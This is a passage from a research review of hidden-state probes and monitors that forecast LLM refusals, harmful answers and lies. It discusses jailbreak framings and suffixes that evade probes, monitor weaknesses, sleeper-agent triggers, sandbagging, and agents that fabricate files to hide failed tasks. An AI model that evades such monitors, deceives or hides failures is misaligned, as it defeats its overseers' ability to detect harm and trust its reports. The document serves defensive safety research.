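The guarantee does carry over if the cutoff is strict enough that no set contains both outcomes. Every set then has one outcome or none, and an empty set counts as a miss. Coverage of 90% therefore means a correct prediction on at least 900 of the 1,000 requests, so at least 90% of the predictions made must be correct. But this requires the system to make a prediction on at least 90% of requests, which rules out a probe that makes one on 15% of KnownUnknown.

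In their experiments, Ashok and May used a different rule. They chose the lowest confidence threshold above which the probe was right on at least 90% of validation cases, and deferred on every case if no threshold met that standard. This rule correctly targets the accuracy of the predictions made, but it is an ordinary empirical cutoff, and the coverage theorem doesn't apply to it.

Sampling error can be large here. If 50 validation cases lie above a threshold and the probe gets 45 of them right, the threshold passes, but a probe with a true accuracy of only 80% would do that well about one time in twenty. The rule also picks the lowest passing threshold out of many, which favours thresholds that pass by chance. These effects can be expected to produce shortfalls like the one on the JSON task, which reached 84% against a target of 90%.

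Choosing the threshold on one set of examples and testing it unchanged on another fixes this problem, but requires more data. If the probe then gets 29 out of 29 predictions right, we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 90%, because a probe with exactly 90% accuracy would do this less than 5% of the time. If the probe makes some errors, the same conclusion requires more test examples.

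Even a correct guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the held-out ones, and people who write jailbreaks try to make theirs different. The guarantee is also an average over all requests, so when harmful answers are rare, a monitor can meet it without catching any of them.

Conformal methods fit better where every case gets a prediction. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* gives each prompt a lower bound on how many times one would have to run it before the model gives an unsafe answer, with a guarantee on how often the bounds hold. No prompt is deferred, so the errors can't concentrate in a small group of confident predictions. The target also accounts for the model's randomness, since a prompt that gets an unsafe answer once in 500 runs poses a different risk from one that gets it every other time.

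### Recognising harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gave one reason not to forecast refusals from the harmfulness of a request, and jailbreaks are another. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) found that under many jailbreaks, the model complies even though its middle layers still contain a signal that marks the request as harmful. The paper calls this a "recognition–enforcement gap".

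The study trained probes, which are small neural networks, to detect harmful requests from the last prompt token at every layer of seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It then disguised harmful requests, for example by adding a role-play or claiming that the request was for fiction. Role-play rewrites cut the models' refusals by 41%, but the performance of probes in the middle layers dropped by only 6%. This suggests that recognising harm is not enough to make a model refuse.

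The location of the change within the network fits this account. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states for a request it had refused with those for a rewritten version. The similarity held steady through the middle layers, then dropped sharply after layer 25 of 28. They interpret this as late layers, which are closer to choosing the next word, overriding a signal from earlier ones.

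How much these probes detect is less certain. They were trained on 1,000 harmful prompts derived from sexually explicit images and 1,000 benign descriptions of home scenes. One pair contrasts "three hot redheads" having fun in a living room with three red-haired friends having a great time there. On Qwen3-4B the probes already worked well after the first layer, which suggests that they rely heavily on vocabulary.

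Probes on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 91.1% of a set of 5,000 jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues list almost exactly the same accuracy for their full detector on this set, as one would expect if every prompt in it counts as harmful. In that case, the figure doesn't measure false alarms. On a mixed collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic prompts, the detector's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the model.

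Liu and colleagues warn that separable hidden states don't show that a model understands malicious intent. I think the gap survives this objection, because whatever the probes detect was still there when the refusals disappeared.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, found a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B. They projected the model's hidden states onto two dimensions for three groups of requests: safe ones, harmful ones that the model refused and harmful ones that it answered. In the deeper layers, the line that best separated safe from harmful requests was nearly perpendicular to the line that separated refusals from compliance. This angle is rough evidence because the full space has thousands of dimensions, but it agrees with the other results.

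To predict compliance, a probe needs to be trained on examples labelled by whether the model complied. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports over 80% accuracy for probes that use the model's internal state at the last prompt token to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, but these probes transfer poorly to types of attack they weren't trained on.

### SafeSwitch

Han and colleagues built their system, SafeSwitch, around this separation. A harmful answer requires a harmful request and a model that goes along with it, so they trained one probe for each and multiplied the results:

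p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

SafeSwitch multiplies the estimated probability that a request is harmful by the estimated probability that the model will comply, and intervenes if the product is above 0.5. If the request is almost certainly harmful (0.95) but the model will probably refuse (0.2 for compliance), the product is 0.19 and SafeSwitch doesn't intervene. If compliance rises to 0.8, the product is 0.76 and it does. Two probe outputs of 0.7 don't trigger an intervention, since their product is 0.49. Operators can lower the threshold to make the system more cautious.

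A few tokens of the answer should help the compliance probe, because much of the uncertainty about compliance is gone once the model has written "Sure, here is" or "I'm sorry". They add nothing about the request, which was complete before the answer began. The request probe can even get worse at a later token, because the hidden state there is also used to choose the next word, which may make information about the request harder to extract. It therefore makes sense to run the request probe at the end of the prompt and the compliance probe a few tokens later.

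When the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch switches on what Han and colleagues call a refusal head. A model's last step multiplies the final hidden state h by a large matrix T to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The refusal head is a second matrix of the same size, R, which SafeSwitch adds to the first:

- normal scores = T·h
- scores after an alarm = (T + R)·h

Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write refusals that explain what is wrong with each request, and trained R on them while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. R therefore raises the scores of words that begin or continue a refusal. R amounts to less than 6% of the model's parameters and acts only at the last step, so the system can keep the hidden states it has already computed for the prompt.

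The probes control the refusal head because leaving it on all the time would make the model refuse harmless requests too. Han and colleagues report that the probes reach an F1 above 90% and that the method reduces harmful outputs by about 80% on two safety benchmarks, with similar performance on ordinary question answering. Other responses to an alarm, such as stopping generation or steering the model, need the same kind of trigger.

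That trigger is the weak point, because whenever it fails to fire, the refusal head stays off and the model answers as it would have anyway. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports tests of a simplified SafeSwitch-style monitor on three models. The monitor uses a probe on the final prompt token to classify the request as safe or unsafe. The probe caught between 96.2% and 100% of the requests in two standard sets of plainly harmful requests. It caught most of the harmful requests from a third set too, but missed a substantial fraction of them when the experimenters wrapped them in jailbreak templates.

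This seems to conflict with the 6% drop that Liu and colleagues measured. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. In their experiments, no layer was robust to every rewrite. For instance, when a prompt began with a fictional framing, the harm could still be detected from the early layers of Qwen3-4B but mostly not from the final layers. Their detector therefore combines several layers.

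Combining layers also helps against attackers who know about the probe. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to find suffixes that would push the probe's score below its detection threshold. The search always succeeded against a single-layer probe, taking 13 steps on average, but succeeded in at most 58% of cases against the multi-layer version after up to 500 steps. The 58% figure is hard to reconcile with their summary claim of over 94% detection accuracy under this kind of attack. The search optimised only the probe's score, so a suffix that fooled the probe did not necessarily make the model give a harmful answer.

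A system that fails to detect a harmful request can check again while the model is answering. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, 2026) uses safety signals that remain in a model's hidden states while it writes a harmful response.

### After one token

In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal and colleagues trace a range of attacks to one weakness. Safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a response, so forcing a chatbot to begin with "Sure, let me help you" can be enough to make it comply.

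The first token of an answer can make a refusal much easier to predict. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 60% of the time. Before the answer starts, even a perfect probe can only give a 60% chance of refusal, so its forecast will often look wrong. But if the model nearly always refuses after opening with "I" and nearly always complies after "Sure", the probe can make a nearly certain prediction after one token, before the user has seen anything harmful.

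ForeSight makes its forecast at this point. Wang and colleagues let the model write one token, save the hidden state at every layer, and reduce it in four steps:

1. For each layer, they train a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. They rank the numbers in the hidden state by how much weight the classifier gives them, and keep the top ones until these account for 35% of the total.
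3. They group the numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples, and replace each group with its average.
4. They scale each layer by how well its classifier did on validation data, join the layers together, and train a small neural network on the result.

In an ablation on HarmEval, a set of harmful prompts, the compression reduced 92,160 numbers to 648. (The 92,160 can't be right for Llama-3.1-8B, the model named there, which has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 in total.) Accuracy rose from 74.42% to 79.07%. On a test set of 86 answers, that is 68 right instead of 64, so the evidence for the elaborate compression in this test is a difference of four answers.

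Wang and colleagues compared ForeSight with nine other methods on five datasets and two models. ForeSight had the highest F1 in nine of the ten dataset-model combinations. The strength of this evidence depends on how many harmful answers each test contained.

### Counting the harmful answers

ForeSight's 33-point lead on HarmEval, with Qwen3-8B as the model, depended on a single harmful answer. The three judge models agreed that 458 of Qwen3-8B's 550 answers were safe and 9 were harmful, and Wang and colleagues dropped the other 83. They say they set aside a tenth of the data for testing, but the reported accuracies are consistent with a fifth of the data, or 94 answers.

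ForeSight's F1 of 83.06, averaged over both classes, works out as one hit and one false alarm:

- F1 for the harmful class = 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 1) = 0.667
- F1 for the safe class = 2 × 92 / (2 × 92 + 1) = 0.995
- average = 0.831

Another hidden-state method, Latent Guard, has an accuracy of 97.87% and an F1 of 50.00 on the same test. That pair is impossible if the F1 is averaged over both classes, but it fits an F1 for the harmful class alone, with one hit and two false alarms. Latent Guard apparently caught the same harmful answer as ForeSight and raised one more false alarm. If its F1 were averaged over both classes, as ForeSight's was, it would be 74.5, and the gap between the two methods would shrink from 33 points to less than nine. CatQA, another of the five datasets, also has only nine harmful answers from Qwen3-8B across all its splits.

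Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers more often, which makes it a better test. ForeSight's scores for it on HarmEval are consistent with a test set of 34 harmful and 52 safe answers, in which ForeSight caught 27 of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of the safe ones. That gives a recall of 79%, a false-alarm rate of 21% and a precision of 71%. A single token therefore provides a real signal, but the false-alarm rate is far too high for a system that stops answers automatically. The rate could be much lower on everyday requests, since the safe answers here are mostly responses to harmful prompts.

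The errors Wang and colleagues describe again point to the gap between recognising harm and refusing. Some false alarms came from sensitive prompts that the model had handled safely, where the hidden state apparently reflected the danger of the request more than the danger of the answer. The misses included jailbreaks that used role-play or hypothetical framing, and harmful answers padded with disclaimers.

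ForeSight also did worse on new data when Wang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four. For Llama, the average F1 was between 42 and 59, depending on the training set, compared with 73 when training and test data came from the same source. For Qwen, it was between 59 and 72, compared with 77. A monitor that flags nothing can score from 38 to 50 on this measure, so the weakest Llama results may be no better than that.

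It is still unclear how much the first token adds. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on first-token states, found it less accurate on the last state of the prompt, and concluded that the first token contributes new information. That is plausible, but the classifier may have been less accurate because it was trained at a different position. The same doubt applies to the mid-answer dip that Dong and colleagues found with reused probes. Training a separate classifier at each position would settle the question.

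They also tried using the forecast to prevent harmful answers. For 25 prompts that had led Llama to a harmful answer, they drew new first tokens until ForeSight gave a low risk score, then let the model continue. They found a low-risk first token for 21 of the prompts, and 17 of the final answers were safe. Some of the 25 prompts would have produced safe answers on a second attempt anyway, so the experiment needs a comparison with first tokens drawn at random.

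## Can a harmful answer be predicted while the model is still reasoning?

A harmful answer can be predicted while the model is still reasoning, and the prediction usually improves as the reasoning goes on. In the main experiment, by Chan and colleagues, a linear probe's F1 rose from about 50 before the first sentence of reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Experiments on other models suggest that the outcome is often settled much earlier, sometimes at the first token. Part of the early signal probably comes from the request rather than the reasoning. Chan and colleagues also tested only harmful requests, so they did not measure the probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary ones.

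### A label for every sentence

Chan and colleagues used open reasoning models whose safety training had weakened while they learned to reason. The main one, s1.1-7B, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions to science and maths problems. It sometimes refuses harmful prompts and sometimes gives harmful answers, and a probe needs examples of both.

Every cut in a reasoning trace gets its own label, so a few hundred prompts yield thousands of examples. With reasoning limited to 500 tokens, the StrongReject traces averaged 33 sentences and gave 10,263 labelled examples. Raising the limit to 4,000 tokens increased the average to 239 sentences and the total to 74,926 examples. Each benchmark's automated judge classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

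The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state. For each cut, it uses 50 numbers, which are the state's positions along the directions in which the training states vary most (their principal components). The fit gives extra weight to the rarer class.

With so few prompts, a larger classifier can easily overfit. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states did worse than the linear probe at every training size, and when trained on little data it never identified a safe answer. The linear probe was already useful with 50 examples.

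### Comparing the probe with readers of the trace

Chan and colleagues compared the probe with several monitors that read the text of the trace. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, received instructions but no examples. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a text classifier, for the task. They also ran each benchmark's harm classifier on the trace instead of the answer. These are the F1 scores for s1.1-7B with 500 tokens of reasoning:

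| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Benchmark's harm classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

F1 is calculated here with safe answers as the positive class, and about 27% of the StrongReject answers were safe. A monitor that called every answer safe would have a precision of 27% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 43, which makes it a stronger baseline than random guessing. On StrongReject, ModernBERT barely beats this baseline, while the probe beats it by a wide margin.

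Seven computer science graduate students also tried the task on 60 traces. Those who first saw 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and those who saw none averaged 57. With groups this small, the difference may be noise. Their accuracies were 76% and 78%, respectively, but labelling every answer harmful would be about 73% accurate on the full StrongReject set. Several students reported that the model could call a request harmful in its trace and still give a harmful answer. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had a higher F1 than either group, although this alone doesn't show that the hidden states contain information missing from the text.

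The probe's lead was smaller on two models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. The probe's F1 was 56.3 on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 58.0 on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On the Llama model, a text classifier outperformed the probe when scored across all thresholds, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 61.1 against 54.2.

### Prior and foresight

Chan and colleagues describe each forecast with two numbers. The prior is the number of reasoning sentences the model has written when the probe makes its prediction, and the foresight is the number still to come before the answer. If the probe runs after sentence 20 and the model answers after sentence 70, the prior is 20 and the foresight is 50.

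They first trained a separate probe for each combination of prior and foresight, using s1.1-7B with a 4,000-token budget. With a prior of 30 to 40 sentences, F1 stayed around 50 to 60 even at a foresight of 50. With a prior of five or fewer, F1 dropped to 35–40 for distant answers. If the share of safe answers was close to 27%, labeling every answer safe would have done as well as these short-prior probes.

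Chan and colleagues then measured how F1 changed with the share of the trace already written. It rose roughly in a straight line, from about 50 with none of the trace to 75–80 with all of it, and the line was almost the same for budgets of 500 and 4,000 tokens. They conclude that a monitor needs about half the trace for a reliable prediction. Half the trace is around 120 sentences at the larger budget, so a prediction made then would still come long before the answer.

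A probe trained only to classify the answer given immediately after a reasoning trace was better at predicting later answers than the probes trained specifically to predict them. Chan and colleagues infer that the outcome may be largely settled early, with later sentences mostly reinforcing it. If the answer after sentence 20 is usually the same as the answer after sentence 70, a probe that predicts the first will usually predict the second too.

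The amount of training data could also explain this result. A probe for one combination of prior and foresight gets at most one example per trace, while the general probe can apparently learn from every cut. Its labels are probably cleaner too, because fewer random choices separate the hidden state from the answer. Training both probes on the same number of examples would show how much of the advantage comes from early settling.

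### When does the outcome settle?

The steady rise in the probe's F1 on the s1.1 models is evidence that the first few sentences of reasoning don't fix every outcome. If they did, the probe should gain little from the rest of the trace. The results for the R1-distilled models are more consistent with outcomes being settled early, because F1 levelled off partway through.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured without a probe when a reasoning trace settles whether the model will refuse. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write ten new endings from each point. If some endings refuse and others don't, the outcome is not yet settled. For each model, they chose 32 prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes but answers from the same trace agreed.

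On these prompts, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had often settled on complying or refusing after one sentence of reasoning. When its reasoning about an identity theft request began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied in almost all of 15 runs. When it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model always refused. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually.

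In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced models to start their reasoning with "Safety". Harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 37% to 4% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49% to 20% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the start of the reasoning can change the outcome. But these models normally begin with words like "Okay" or "Alright" even when they go on to refuse, so the first word they choose on their own gives little indication of whether they will refuse.

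The hidden state at the first reasoning token predicts refusal much better than the token's text does. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained linear probes on this hidden state in four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while classifiers that used only the token's text were near chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

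Ri and colleagues also cut traces at 20%, 40% and so on, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. For a cut with refusal rate q, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when half the responses are refusals and 0 when all eight agree. With only 20% of the trace, it averaged below 0.2, which is about the value for a 95-to-5 split. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point. However, if the model stops reasoning at each cut, the measure shows only that answers from the same cut agree. A trace that gave eight refusals at 20% and eight harmful answers at 100% would score 0 both times.

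Their comparison of answers with and without reasoning is more direct. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each setting. The majority outcome was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign.

### How much comes from the topic?

If reasoning leaves most outcomes unchanged, a probe can do well by learning which requests a model tends to refuse. Chan and colleagues tested on new prompts, so memorising prompts wouldn't help, but a probe could still learn that the model usually refuses one kind of crime and helps with another. This may largely explain the F1 of about 50 before any reasoning. The later rise is harder to explain by topic alone, because the request stays the same throughout the trace. However, the topic may become easier for the probe to detect as the model discusses it.

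Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts that the model refused in some traces and complied with in others, so the topic doesn't always determine the outcome. These prompts would make a good test for a probe, because one that could tell the two kinds of trace apart for a single request would be detecting something about the course of the reasoning. A high score across many different requests can't establish this, since the probe might only be detecting the topic.

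### Recognising harm partway through a trace

A probe can also give a confident early reading of the wrong property. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a refusal probe on the ends of finished responses and applied it throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before a harmful answer, a drop they call the "refusal cliff".

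Yin and colleagues think the model intends to refuse and something suppresses the intention. But the high scores may simply mean that the probe learned to recognise harmful requests, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. The drop in the score does seem to matter for behaviour. When Yin and colleagues disabled a small set of attention heads that lowered the refusal score, the share of harmful answers fell below 10%.

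They also found that ending the reasoning early made poorly aligned models refuse more often. For those models, the answer from a shortened trace is not a reliable substitute for the answer the full trace would produce. A shortened trace labelled safe based on its answer may come from a run that would have ended in harm.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe one way that s1.1-7B comes to comply with harmful requests while reasoning. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the model writes that the request is problematic, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the prompt suggests this, and it helps. In another trace, about a website promoting white supremacy, they used one direction in the hidden states to measure compliance and another to measure perceived harmfulness. As the model invented innocent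 explanations for the request, compliance rose and perceived harmfulness fell. A prediction made before those explanations would have missed this change.

### Following the score through the trace

If a probe's score can change during reasoning, the sequence of scores might be more informative than a single score. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues call this sequence a probe trajectory in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (first released in May 2026). They tested the idea on seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

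Their probe is a set of small neural networks, one for every second layer in the later part of the model. Each network converts a token's hidden state into a shorter list of numbers and keeps the highest value each number has reached so far. A weighted sum of these maxima gives the layer's score, and another weighted sum combines the layers' scores. The maxima never fall, but the score can because some weights are negative. For example, if a layer has two numbers with weights +1 and −1, and the first token gives (2, 0), the layer's score is 2. If the next token gives (1, 3), the maxima become (2, 3) and the score drops to −1.

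Keeping the maxima also makes the score steadier. The score from a probe that used only the current token changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then summarised each trajectory with 55 features, such as its final value, slope and largest fall from a peak. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, used these features to predict whether the answer would be harmful. They compared it with the same probe's final score across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data:

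| AUROC of the final score alone | Combinations | Average gain from the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 34 | +21.7 points |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | +6.8 points |
| 80 or above | 49 | 0.0 points |

The trajectory therefore helps when the original probe transfers badly. One of the largest gains was for Gemma-4-12B on a set of prompts called Aegis, where AUROC rose from 30.7 to 80.2. Much of that gain reflects how badly the original probe failed, since an AUROC of 30.7 is worse than chance and reversing the probe's scores would give 69.3. The gain is still real, because an operator without labelled Aegis data wouldn't know to reverse them.

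The two methods also learned from different labels. The probe learned from existing conversations labeled harmful or safe in a dataset, whereas the trajectory classifier, a random forest, learned from each model's own answers. On WildGuardTest, the main harmfulness test, the original probe's final score averaged 91.8 across the seven models, and the trajectory classifier averaged 96.4. When a probe of the same design was trained on the models' own answers, its final score alone averaged 96.0. Most of the improvement on familiar data could therefore come from better labels. The features that mattered most for harmfulness also described the trajectory's end rather than its path.

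Chrabąszcz and colleagues also ran the classifier on only the first part of each trace:

| Share of the trace | AUROC for harmful answers | AUROC for maths errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| 25% | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| 50% | 93.1 | 83.0 |
| 100% | 94.4 | 84.2 |

The high starting point for harm is consistent with the weak early forecasts in Chan and colleagues' experiment. The classifier also uses the probe's scores on the prompt, and the test sets mix harmful requests with benign ones, so recognising a benign request is often enough to predict a safe answer. Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their forecasts couldn't rely on this.

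### Mathematical errors

A live monitor can't be set to stop at 5% of a trace, because the trace's final length isn't known in advance. In the maths column, the first 5% seems as informative as the whole, but with fixed token limits, AUROC for maths errors rose from 77.7 at 50 tokens to 83.1 at 4,000 and was still rising. For harmful answers, it levelled off after about 1,000 tokens.

Trace length may also help the classifier. Hard problems tend to produce long traces and more errors, and 5% of a long trace contains more tokens than 5% of a short one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues removed the token count from the features and argue that length doesn't explain the result, but some remaining features, such as the number of peaks in the score, can vary with length.

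The trajectory's advantage in maths was also less general. With one category of competition problems held out at a time, the trajectory classifier beat the final score in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points on average. Only eight of the gains were significant after correction for multiple tests, and seven of those came from Gemma-4-12B. Training on competition problems and testing on grade-school ones, or the reverse, gave no gain for five of the seven models. An earlier draft reported the opposite, because its classifiers were trained partly on the test data and it gave only the best of three.

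Predicting that an answer will be wrong is also different from locating the step where the reasoning failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil (2026) tested a correctness probe halfway through the reasoning traces of an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe missed 81% of the wrong answers in traces where a single step had made recovery impossible, and 47% of those in traces where another attempt would have succeeded. No single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

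### Limits of the tests

Chan and colleagues studied models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had received no further safety training after learning to reason. Yong and Bach found that models of this kind gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of StrongReject prompts, compared with under 5% before they were trained to reason. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to s1.1-7B's training data raised its refusal rate above 95%. A monitor for that version would have far fewer harmful answers to train on, and those answers might arise in different ways.

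Safety training can also weaken the signal. Ri and colleagues found that training a model on safety reasoning from other sources reduced the AUROC of their first-token probes by about 0.11, while using the model's own reasoning left it roughly unchanged.

Chan and colleagues also tested only whether a model complies with a harmful request, so their results don't cover deception or failures such as endless repetition.

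They also don't report a false-alarm rate, and it can't be calculated from F1 for safe answers alone. Suppose precision and recall for safe answers are both 69% on 1,000 traces, of which 270 lead to safe answers. The probe would catch 647 of the 730 harmful answers, or 89%, but would wrongly flag 83 of the 270 safe ones, or 31%. The safe answers in this test are mostly refusals, so the user loses little when one is stopped. Users would lose much more if the probe flagged ordinary requests at a similar rate.

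Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported detection rates for one difficult group, the 508 cases in which the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe responses, the probe's final score detected 38.4% of these cases and the trajectory classifier detected 42.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

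## Can a lie be predicted before it is told?

A probe can sometimes predict a lie before the model tells it, but there is less evidence for this than for refusals or harmful answers. The most direct test used AI agents that had run into trouble with a task and would later either admit it or cover it up. After an agent's first step, its hidden states gave almost no indication of which it would do, but after ten steps they predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.80. Most other deception probes only detect lies in statements the model has already made.

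### Lies and errors

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may only be mistaken. It is lying if it represents the right answer, Canberra, and says Sydney anyway. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, turn this into two measurements on questions with known answers:

- hallucination rate = 1 − P(true answer when asked plainly)
- lying rate = 1 − P(true answer when given a reason to lie)

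If a model names the right capital 98% of the time when asked plainly and 5% of the time when told to lie, its hallucination rate is 2% and its lying rate is 95%. The low hallucination rate is evidence that the model knows the answer, and therefore that the wrong answers it gives when told to lie are lies. Predicting factual errors is a separate problem from predicting lies.

### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

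In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published a probe, often called the Apollo probe, that targets the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train it:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
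3. Discard the hidden states of the last five tokens. What remains is an opening like "The blue whale is the", which could still end in a truth or a falsehood.
4. Train a linear classifier on the remaining hidden states to tell which instruction the model received.

The words are the same in both copies, so the classifier can only use the differences the instruction makes in the hidden states. Dropping the last tokens keeps it from relying on whether the finished statement is true.

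The probe is therefore trained on a point before the model states the fact, which would suit forecasting. But people usually use it to classify whole responses. They average its scores over all of an answer's tokens, which is possible only once the model has finished.

Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe reached AUROCs above 96 on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). It also tended to flag fiction and harmless role-play.

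One of its headline results could be reproduced only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The threshold should have been set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary responses, with each response scored by the average score of its tokens. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and used the score that 1% of them exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the share of lies caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold was stricter, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

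### Different lies need different probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same method on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using ten deception datasets. With the original pair of instructions, the average AUROC was 68.9. They then wrote 57 other pairs, some of which described a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe, chosen on held-out examples, averaged 72.1. Picking the best deception-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 79.7, though the gain varied a great deal:

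| Dataset | Original instructions | Best-matched instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false identity | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Spreading disinformation | 84.2 | 90.1 |
| Sandbagging | 51.8 | 65.7 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 37.4 | 69.7 |

The scores in the right-hand column are biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winning probe by its score on the test data, and among 23 probes, one will often do well partly by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching also tends to help when the kind of deception is known in advance, but it may not be known during live monitoring.

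Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset scored at least 99.3 on nine of the ten. So the hidden states do separate the lies from the honest answers within a dataset, and what is missing is a direction that works across all of them. (Some of those near-perfect probes may have learned quirks of the dataset.)

A probe can rate a new kind of lie as more honest than the truth. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a linear probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B that scored 84 on false claims about the model's identity. On a dataset where the model denied having hazardous knowledge, the probe scored 13, meaning it nearly always rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers.

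In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained a linear probe to tell the finished arguments apart. They deleted the direction the probe had used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated. Removing the signal took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two larger ones. With so many directions available, probes trained on different datasets can easily use very different ones.

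### Before the first word

Some lies show up in a model's hidden states before its answer starts. Huan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and looked at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which word it favours. At those tokens, the middle and late layers already favoured "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

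These states affect what the model says. When Huan and colleagues switched off the feed-forward updates at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, the model often told the truth instead. Attention at the same tokens brought in the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at layers 11 and 12. The result then reached the last token before the answer at around layer 13. The model did not use the formatting tokens this way when answering truthfully.

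This shows that a model can compose a lie before writing any of it. It is weaker evidence that lies can be forecast, because the prompt instructed the model to lie and anyone who read the prompt could have predicted the lie.

Sleeper agents are harder for a human reader to predict because they are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues that scores the last token of the input, before the answer begins, to identify prompts likely to set off the hidden behaviour. The probe worked even when its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. This is a real forecast, but as with refusals, the outcome depends on something the model has already read.

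### Agents that hide a failed task

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied lies that agents tell without being instructed to. They gave agents running on Qwen3-14B, an open model, tasks with a broken tool, a missing file, or a file that lacked the information the task needed. The agent could report the problem, or hide it by guessing or by fabricating the missing file.

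Li and colleagues call the first step that reveals the outcome the decisive step. In a deceptive run, this may be the step where the agent invents a file, while in an honest run it is where the agent reports the failure. The detector uses only the steps before the decisive one. They trained it on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, and each set was half honest and half deceptive.

For each run, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens the agent had written in each step, then over the steps, and kept the result for every layer. They trained a kernel, a function that measures how similar two runs are, to separate honest runs from deceptive ones. The score for a new run is the difference between its distances to the two groups of training runs. Apart from a constant, this works out as

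score = 2 × (average similarity to deceptive runs − average similarity to honest runs)

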